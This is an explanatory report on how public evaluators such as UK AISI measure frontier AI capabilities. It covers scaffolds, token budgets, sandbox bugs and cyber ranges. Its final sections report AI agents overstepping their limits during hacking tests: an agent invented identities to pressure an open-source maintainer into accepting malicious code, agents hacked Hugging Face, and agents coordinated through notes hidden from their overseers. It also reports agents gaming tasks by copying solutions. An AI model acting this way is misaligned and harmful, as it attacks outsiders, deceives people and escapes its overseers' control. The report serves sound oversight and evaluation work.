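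Scores that give partial credit somewhat understate the difference between scaffolds. The rate of fully completed tasks varied across scaffolds by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.5 for GLM-5.3. Full completion often matters most for dangerous capabilities, since an attack that gets through four of five stages may still do no damage. Yao and colleagues also tested choosing a separate scaffold for each model. On held-out tasks, this raised the rate of full completion by about 2.6 points over using one good scaffold for all models, and barely changed the average score.

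Each combination was run only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, deals with this by separating the variation between repeated runs from the variation due to the model, the scaffold and the fit between them.

### Do developers' own coding agents do better?

Developers put a lot of work into their own coding agents, and they can train a model to use the agent they sell with it. If this gives their agents a large advantage, a government evaluator that uses a general-purpose scaffold will understate what customers can already do with the model.

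METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds on two models. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions, compares them and carries out only the best. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it reran Opus with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex.

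Neither developer's agent, Claude Code or Codex, clearly beat the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case it needed more, but the result barely changed.

The test wasn't entirely fair to the developers' agents, which are designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also adapted the two agents only roughly, and it thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately. It did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex.

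A different benchmark produced the opposite result for the same model. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. METR's ReAct may be a better general scaffold than the standard one on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Code may also be better suited to editing large codebases than to METR's more varied tasks.

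Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, paired five newer models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and three Chinese models) with four general scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude with Claude Code and GPT with Codex. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points. On the third, a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude scored 7.9 points lower with it than with a general scaffold. Codex was not the best scaffold for GPT on any of the three.

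So a developer's own agent is worth including in a test, but an evaluator without access to it can probably get a similar score with a good general agent. That is reassuring for state evaluators, who often test a model before its developer has adapted a coding agent to it.

Scores on the same Terminal-Bench tasks varied widely between general scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks with OpenHands and 30% with a minimal scaffold called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% with OpenHands and 60% with PI. An evaluator would therefore have found Claude 8 points ahead of GPT using only OpenHands, but 30 points behind using only PI.

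### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from which scaffolds the researchers compared. Vats and Golev gave three mature coding agents similar prompts to make them more alike, and found small gaps in score. Kapoor and colleagues found large gaps when they compared a specialist scaffold with a generalist one. No study uses a representative sample of the scaffolds evaluators use, so an average gap across these papers would mean very little.

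The scaffold has little room to change the score if a model can solve nearly all of the tasks or almost none. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap on the Terminal-Bench tasks was only 6 points because it scored below 10% with every scaffold. Li and colleagues would have needed easier tasks to learn whether DeepSeek is sensitive to scaffolds.

Many large gaps also have mundane causes. Li and colleagues read matched pairs of runs to find out why the same model succeeded with one scaffold and failed with another. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and on two benchmarks 34 runs got stuck waiting for a last command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this by setting its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. That rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one case Kimi had designed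 a correct solution, sent the faulty command four times, and was cut off before it had written any code. The same design passed with two other scaffolds.

An engineer who noticed these problems could fix many of them quickly, by adding a time limit or a clearer error message. A few days of work on the worse of two released scaffolds would therefore often narrow the gap between them. None of the studies measures the remaining gap, which would be more useful than the original one for deciding how many engineers an evaluator needs.

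*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 52,168 runs to separate two kinds of failure. An agent can finish normally with a wrong answer, or it can crash, run out of time or produce output that the scoring program can't read. The paper found that the scaffold that gave a model its best task scores was sometimes not the one that let it finish most reliably. An evaluator that records only the final score would mistake an unreliable scaffold for a weak model.

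Researchers also disagree about whether scaffolds change the ranking of models. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga (2026) in which the ranking stayed stable while absolute scores shifted. Li and colleagues found reversals in the ranking, as did Gundlach and colleagues on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks. A stable ranking would help a buyer choose a model, but it would help less in deciding whether a model is dangerous, because that depends on the absolute score.

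### Do better models need less scaffolding?

There is good reason to expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as models improve. Early scaffolds made up for things that models did badly, such as planning, remembering what they had tried, and writing commands in the right format. A model that does these things well by itself should perform about equally with any scaffold that gives it a working set of tools. If so, government evaluators would need to do less tuning with each generation of models.

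*Harness-Bench* gives the best support for this view. Scores varied less across the seven scaffolds for models with higher average scores, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without the outlying Qwen model. Starace's Level 1 results for Anthropic's models fit this pattern once the spoiled attempts are excluded, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

This pattern does not hold on harder tasks. On Level 2, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model was about as sensitive to the scaffold as the weakest. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 was one of the two strongest of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, but it had the largest gap, at 27 points.

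Task difficulty could explain both results. A strong model does well on easy tasks with any scaffold, so its scores bunch near the top. On tasks near the limit of its ability, small obstacles in the scaffold can determine whether it succeeds. A weak model might fail those tasks with any scaffold. State evaluators care most about these difficult tasks, so they shouldn't count on the gap between scaffolds disappearing.

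Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will build whatever tools they need as they work, but expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so.

Evidence from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra's good results with PI, suggests that strong models need less elaborate scaffolds. They still need a scaffold that works, and it is hard to predict from a model's general ability which one will work best. Engineers therefore spend less time designing multi-step plans for the model and more time checking that its commands run and that it can see its own errors.

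### How UK AISI approaches elicitation

Almost none of this research tests scaffolds that state evaluators use. The closest is the ReAct agent in Starace's study, which comes from the public collection built on UK AISI's framework. But Starace ran it without modification, and UK AISI would presumably adapt it before an important test. The tasks also differ from those that state evaluators use. Kapoor and colleagues postponed adding a cybersecurity benchmark because it was hard to integrate. Vats and Golev had only six security tasks, and their agents solved 8% to 17% of them. None of the studies covers biological or chemical weapons.

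UK AISI has published its general method for elicitation, though not measurements of how much its own scaffolds gain from it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from 2025, describes a checklist that its Science of Evaluations team drew up over two months to make practices consistent across research teams. UK AISI described the existing methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. The checklist asks researchers to:

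- choose a suitable baseline to compare each improvement with;
- decide what type of analysis they are doing, and run a small pilot study;
- prevent data leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the tuning;
- find and fix glaring failures, and check that the agent uses its tools properly;
- try the full range of prompting techniques that might help;
- report results in a common format, including attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

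A researcher who spends a month tuning a scaffold also has to run the plain scaffold on the same tasks as a baseline, because a good score alone doesn't show that the tuning helped.

Data leakage is a danger because an engineer who adjusts a scaffold until it solves a set of tasks may have fitted it only to those tasks. The usual remedy is to split the tasks, tune the scaffold on one part and report the score on the other. Kapoor and colleagues found a serious case of leakage in a customer-service benchmark whose official scaffold showed the agent worked examples from the test itself. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

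METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures in the final test from "real" ones. If a failure is spurious, such as one caused by a fault in the set-up, the evaluator can repair the fault and run the task again. If the model itself falls short, the evaluator may work on that weakness using the tuning tasks but must leave the failures in the final test as they are. Telling spurious failures from real ones takes skilled staff time, however good the scaffold.

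UK AISI's protocol also links elicitation to the people who might misuse a model. A criminal with little technical skill may use a chatbot or a free coding agent unmodified. A well-funded group could spend weeks building a scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts. The right scaffold for a test therefore depends on which of these attackers worries the government. To estimate what the most capable attacker could do, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

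UK AISI says research has found gains from elicitation comparable to increasing a model's training compute by five to twenty times. It doesn't say how many weeks of work those gains took, which is the main information missing for judging the value of more engineers. The published comparisons mostly swap one finished scaffold for another, which takes computing time and some integration work. To learn what more staff would add, someone would have to give two teams the same model and tasks but different amounts of time to improve the scaffold.

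### An illustrative threshold

Suppose a government decides that a model needs several weeks of expert testing if it can complete at least 65% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose also that an evaluator tests a model on these tasks and gets the same scores that Claude Opus 4.7 got on GAIA's Level 2 questions in Starace's study.

| Scaffold and counting rule | Score | 95% interval | Result at a 65% threshold |
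|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, errors count as failures | 56% | 48–64% | Below |
| Planner-Actor-Rater, errors count as failures | 70% | 62–78% | Above |
| Planner-Actor-Rater, spoiled attempts left out | 84% | 76–91% | Above |

An evaluator that used only ReAct would report that the model was below the threshold, and this would seem statistically sound because the whole interval lies under 65%. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks, not the possibility that the model would have scored higher with another scaffold. Adding more tasks would therefore make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

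In this case, the model is above the threshold with Planner-Actor-Rater under either counting rule. If the threshold were 75%, the counting rule would matter too, because the model scores 70% under one rule and 84% under the other. GPT-5.5 scored between 76% and 82%, so it would be above 65% with any of the three scaffolds.

The mistake would be especially serious under UK AISI's early plan to test in tiers, because a model that scored 56% in the quick tests would never go on to the engineers who might have found the better scaffold.

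One remedy is to treat scores within a set margin below the threshold as inconclusive. If the evaluator expects better elicitation to add at most *g* points, it should keep testing any model whose score plus *g* reaches the threshold. With a margin of 6 points, the size of GPT-5.5's gap, any model scoring 59% or more would get the longer tests. With a margin of 28 points, the cut-off would fall to 37%, and far more models would need an engineer's attention.

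The evaluator can't know the right margin for a new model in advance. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold, which would reveal some of the models whose scores depend heavily on the choice. An evaluator that already has two working scaffolds mostly needs computing time for this, but if it has only one, someone has to build a second before the model arrives.

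## How much do token budgets and set-up errors change the result?

An evaluator also sets a token budget, which limits how long an agent can keep trying. An agent that exhausts its budget fails the task, even if it was a few steps from a solution. Raising the budget takes a one-line change and a larger bill, so extra funding might help more here than extra engineers. But someone has to notice and repair set-up errors.

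### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published evidence that the usual budgets had become too small for hacking tests. AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Earlier models had rarely done better with a larger budget, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

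In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task. The researchers, all at UK AISI, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with a single ReAct scaffold. They also reused AISI's results from 71 capture-the-flag challenges and from The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. This brought the total to 12 models, only two of which were run on all seven tests.

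The study combined three changes to the usual set-up:

- a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the cyber range;
- compaction of the conversation once it passed 130,000 tokens;
- permission to submit up to 999 answers, with a second model ending the attempt if the agent kept repeating itself.

On the five main benchmarks, each model tried every task ten times. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each submission was correct. In the other half, it learned only that the system had saved its answer. That makes nearly 24,000 attempts, with these average gains:

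| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
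| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because later submissions also use tokens, so their sizes can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve tasks and varied widely between models.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This is larger than the small gains in the table because the summary measures from 1 million tokens, while the table measures from the most generous budgets that other evaluators already use. Raising the budget on these tasks would therefore make a large difference for an evaluator who still stops at 1 million tokens but almost none for one who already allows 16 million.

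Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, but the scoring was generous: an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Someone using a model to answer a hard question would not normally have a reliable way to check its answers, but hackers often do, because they find out at once whether a stolen password works.

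Evaluators can also split a fixed budget between separate attempts. Ten short attempts solved 61% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for one long attempt of the same total length. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget added only 3 percentage points, and newer models generally gained less than older ones.

### The shape of the curve

In AISI's hacking tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If *S* is the success rate and *B* the number of tokens per attempt, then

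*S* ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *B*

where *b* is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so each would add a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would then take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

A low token cap lowers results on long tasks first. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed grew about 1.6 to 2 times with each doubling of the time a skilled person would take (an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0). The Last Ones would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

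The token budget changes estimates of models' time horizons. For the strongest models in AISI's data, the length of hacking task they could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who kept to the smaller budget would underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

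It is less clear how much ability remains hidden at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the end of each curve as

*g* = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

and counted a model as still improving if *g* was at least 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models that took the capture-the-flag challenges passed. But that is a low bar, since it requires only 0.3 points from the last doubling. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes would be enough.

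Older and weaker models may not benefit from a larger token budget. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the International Network's joint tests of two open-weight models. One of them, Model E, ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. But doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely raised its score. The agent tended to get stuck and restate the same plan. So running out of tokens doesn't show that the budget caused the failure, though it is a reason to try a larger one.

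### What money buys and what needs an engineer

Larger token budgets are fairly cheap. In March, with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,600 per model, which is probably less than a month of an engineer's time costs.

But the extra tokens help only if the scaffold can handle a long conversation. Suppose each round adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation each time. After 70 rounds, it will have used about 2.5 million tokens. After 200 rounds, it will have used about 20 million, and the conversation will be 200,000 tokens long, which fills the context window of some of the models in the study. Without compaction, the attempt ends there for those models, and the rest of a 50-million-token budget goes unused.

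Someone had to write the compaction software, but most evaluators can now just turn it on. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacking and defending security agents, used Inspect's automatic compaction and capped the dollar cost of each run. Repeated submissions are also easy to add to the loop. Once this software exists, evaluators can get most of the measured gain just by spending more money. The exact share is unknown because McFadyen and colleagues used compaction throughout, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the larger budget.

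Evaluators still need engineers to keep the sandbox running for hours or days, and to build tasks hard enough to occupy an agent for that long. Choosing the token budget also takes some analysis. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the agent spends tokens on hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for saving money. A government worried about a well-funded attacker should test with a larger budget, since such an attacker might be willing to pay ten times the minimum for one success.

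AISI is trying to predict results at high token budgets from cheaper runs, and to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result. If that works, evaluators would save money and could test more models before a deadline.

### Bugs in the joint exercise

UK AISI led the cybersecurity part of the International Network's exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office. The Office has therefore tested agents itself, at least on open-weight models. The two models attempted Cybench, in a version that CAISI had adapted, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges. They had ten attempts at each task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python code. The evaluators then changed one setting at a time.

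Rewriting the prompt did not help. The participants drafted several prompts, tried them on Model E, and chose two for the full comparison. One asked for more explicit reasoning, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell from 67.5% with the original prompt to about 62% with either new one. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one and 50.8% with the other. The statistical analysis found no significant effect, so the declines could be due to chance. A better prompt may exist, since the comparison covered only two new prompts and two models, but the results give little reason to think that a few days of prompt writing would have raised these scores.

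Removing the Python tool affected scores less than costs. Both models ran Python from the command line instead, which on Intercode multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. Such a fault would be visible in the bill but not in a published score. High temperature lowered one model's score. The detailed results suggest this was Model E, but the exercise's conclusions name Model F.

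The bugs came from the virtual machines and the tasks. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a bug in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

Tasks 7 and 79 both had set-up errors. In Task 7, the agent had to download a file, but its machine could not find the web address, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. Both models failed all ten attempts. In Task 79, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and the participants blamed this for four failures in ten attempts.

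These errors could have changed which model scored higher. If every failed attempt with a suspected bug had succeeded, Model F's score would have risen from about 57% to 74%, overtaking Model E's, which would have risen from about 68% to 72%. The true effect is almost certainly smaller. A keyword search for bugs also catches timeouts that the agent caused itself, for example by trying to factor far too large a number. The tasks were also usually still solvable. In Task 79, a list of the files showed the correct name, so a better agent could have worked out the mistake.

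In a separate scan, a language model flagged failed internet connections in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks and in very few easy ones. This may be because agents look online for help when they are stuck. But the participants defined "hard" as a success rate below 50%, so some tasks may have counted as hard only because the sandbox had no internet access.

### Reading transcripts

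An earlier UK AISI study shows how reviewing transcripts, or run logs, can uncover this kind of problem. AISI examined 6,390 attempts by nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, at its 71 private hacking challenges. Staff first read failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, and used keyword searches and a language model to check selected ones for the problems they had noticed.

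One model, B4, had an unusual number of very long transcripts. About 30% of its attempts ran to roughly 800 messages, and nearly all of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 kept submitting "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" as if it were the flag, and the harness kept marking it wrong. B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had refused, although the pass rate alone would have made the model look bad at hacking.

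Some other models gave up and asked the user for help when no user was present. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though it was set to "high". The newest model from each of the two developers rarely gave up, but one of them still triggered a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts. Some of these problems may therefore disappear as models improve, without any work by the evaluator, but refusals are more likely to need the developer's help.

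Staff who read only failures will miss cheating, because a cheating agent usually passes. AISI made one check for suspect passing runs. It looked for extremely short transcripts, which could mean that a model had guessed the flag or that the scorer was broken, and found none. CAISI described several successful cheats in a 2025 post about its own agent tests. Some agents looked up solutions to hacking challenges online. Others crashed a server with a crude attack instead of exploiting the particular weakness the task was meant to test.

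A reviewer has to know how the task was supposed to work to catch such cases. A program can flag every successful run in which the agent visited a website, but someone has to decide whether the agent was reading a software manual or copying the answer. Language models used for the first review flag some runs wrongly and miss others, so people need to check a sample of both the flagged and unflagged runs.

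### The Zero Energy error

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range had strong defences and no deliberate weaknesses.

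The agents started on a machine connected to the network, with no login for any of the company's Windows accounts. They had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an intruder can sometimes log in with it directly.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the twelfth was lost to an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A cap of 50 million tokens would have cut off GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

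AISI also disclosed a mistake in the range. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a badly configured router let an agent forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected services and domain controllers (the servers that manage Windows accounts) from its starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines as the design intended.

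The results therefore show that the models could defeat hardened internal systems once they could reach them, but not that they could have got through the outer layer of defences. The agents had to form and test hypotheses about those internal systems, and build or repair their own tools. Most of the gap between the models also remains after accounting for the faulty router. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same fault and still failed, although some of the newer models' advantage may lie in noticing the shortcut.

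Zero Energy was meant to test a well-defended network with no planted route, but a badly configured router accidentally gave the agents a way in. Finding it is still a legitimate success if the question is whether the model could break into a typical company, because real networks have badly configured routers too.

AISI could measure the effect by repairing the router and repeating the runs. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price would cost about $2,000. The security centre reviewed the network's design, but a sound design doesn't guarantee that every machine is set up as planned. To find the fault earlier, someone would have needed time to attack the finished range before the models did.

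Other choices made the range easier than a real target. No defenders were watching, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because the feature worked badly with the range's layered virtual machines. But a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

### Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them

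Most accidental faults lower scores, because an agent needs many things to work and a random fault is more likely to break one of them than to reveal the answer. Missing files, ignored settings, early cut-offs and refusals make a model look weaker than it is. Scores rise when the set-up omits defences or gives the agent something a real attacker would lack, such as a published solution, inside access or a reliable signal that its answer is wrong.

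Stronger models probably suffer less from set-up errors that make a task harder and benefit more from those that make it easier. They are better at finding a misnamed file, replacing a missing tool or spotting a gap in the network. If so, bugs exaggerate the improvement from one generation of models to the next, while low token caps hide some of it. An evaluator who raises the cap without checking the sandbox could go from underestimating that improvement to overestimating it.

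A dangerous model may be released without adequate safeguards if a government's evaluators score its capabilities too low. Too high a score may lead to needless restrictions, and developers will be less inclined to trust the next warning.

An evaluator can at least show how much its errors might change the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and the logs show that 12 of the failures involved a broken file and 5 of the successes relied on a copied solution. The score would be 35% if the copied solutions count as failures and nothing else changes. It could be as high as 52% if all 12 failures would have succeeded with a working file and the 5 runs that copied a solution would have succeeded without it. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to repair the sandbox and repeat every attempt at the affected tasks, because repeating only the failures would push the score up.

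## Can public evaluators run dangerous tests and host models securely?

A badly configured sandbox can expose people outside the test to attack, as well as distort a score. In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI hacking test used their internet connection to target real people and organisations.

An evaluator has to contain an agent under test so that it can't act outside the test. Its separate job of protection is to keep a model and its confidential details from thieves and from staff who don't need them. For containment, engineers mainly worry about what the agent can send out, while for protection they worry about who can get in. They have to guard a model's parameters (also called its weights), information about unreleased products, and the evaluator's own private test tasks.

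An evaluator can run dangerous tests safely but fail to host models securely, or the reverse. When it tests a closed model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's computers, but the agent's commands run in the evaluator's sandbox, so the evaluator still has to contain the agent.

Running dangerous tests and hosting models securely overlap when an agent learns something confidential. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent with an open internet connection could publish such details.

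### The July 2026 incident

The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs in total. The agents worked in virtual machines with open internet access. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests. It chose these settings to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models.

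In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Most were part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

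Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one run, so the other nine out-of-bounds runs must have been Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its total. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. An agent that finds an account left by an earlier agent has a different task from one that starts with nothing. This also makes the hacking scores harder to interpret.

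The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The weak point was the internet connection, which AISI had provided so that agents could download tools. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It knew how to build fine-grained network controls, since it already had them in all its other evaluations, but it had not added them to its cyber ranges.

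Faulty prompts also contributed by wrongly leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

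The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the misbehaviour had by then gone unnoticed for up to three days. Monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have raised the alarm sooner, but AISI had none.

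Nine days before the alert, AISI closed an advertisement for a security engineer whose possible projects included building detection systems tailored to model evaluations. This suggests that AISI knew it needed better monitoring and wanted more staff to build it. A staff shortage is a less convincing explanation for the open internet connection, because turning it off would have taken almost no engineering, although replacing it with filtered access would have taken more.

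### Nine weeks of repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring, and better design of the evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity that week.

Restricting an agent's internet access is difficult. Without any connection, the agent can't download the tools that a real attacker would use. An evaluator could allow only approved websites, but people use code-sharing sites both to download tools and to contact each other. A simple filter can identify the site but not whether the agent is downloading or posting, because the rest of the request is encrypted. Engineers can route requests through a program that decrypts and inspects them. They can also copy the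 permitted tools onto a server inside the test environment and cut the outside connection, but someone must then keep the copies up to date and guess which tools an agent might need.

Real-time monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is full of commands that would look alarming anywhere else. The monitor has to distinguish attacks on the simulated network from attacks on anyone else. The traffic's destination helps, but an agent may have a legitimate reason to contact an outside site. A monitor that blocks too much will stop valid attempts and lower the model's score, so evaluators also have to test whether their safety controls distort the results.

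As part of the design changes, AISI promised more checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it by the intended route. These checks will not catch everything, as the badly configured router in Zero Energy showed.

The Australian government's own guidance on such tests, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and testing the emergency shutdown in advance. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Newer models do not reliably behave better. In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models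 had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people use.

AISI called the work it had finished by October a first phase. It had cleared most of its testing to resume, so some presumably remained paused. AISI had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour and to arrange an independent review by METR. In August, AISI and METR were still discussing the review's scope. The audit could take a long time because cyber range runs produce very long logs.

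The pause covered only the riskiest cyber tests, and AISI's other research continued. But nine weeks is a long time at the current pace of model releases. During the pause, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Mythos 5.1 release was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. It is unclear whether the pause was a factor.

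The repairs also took staff away from other work. AISI says multiple teams took part, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but doesn't give the number of people. If five engineers worked on the repairs full-time for nine weeks, that would be 45 engineer-weeks. At the 4 to 7.5 engineer-weeks per model estimated earlier, the same people could have tested 6 to 11 new models on existing hacking challenges.

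### OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures

The leading developers employ large engineering teams, but their agents also attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that refused fewer hacking requests. Like AISI, OpenAI had left out the classifiers to measure the models' maximum ability.

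OpenAI's monitoring failed for much longer than AISI's. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

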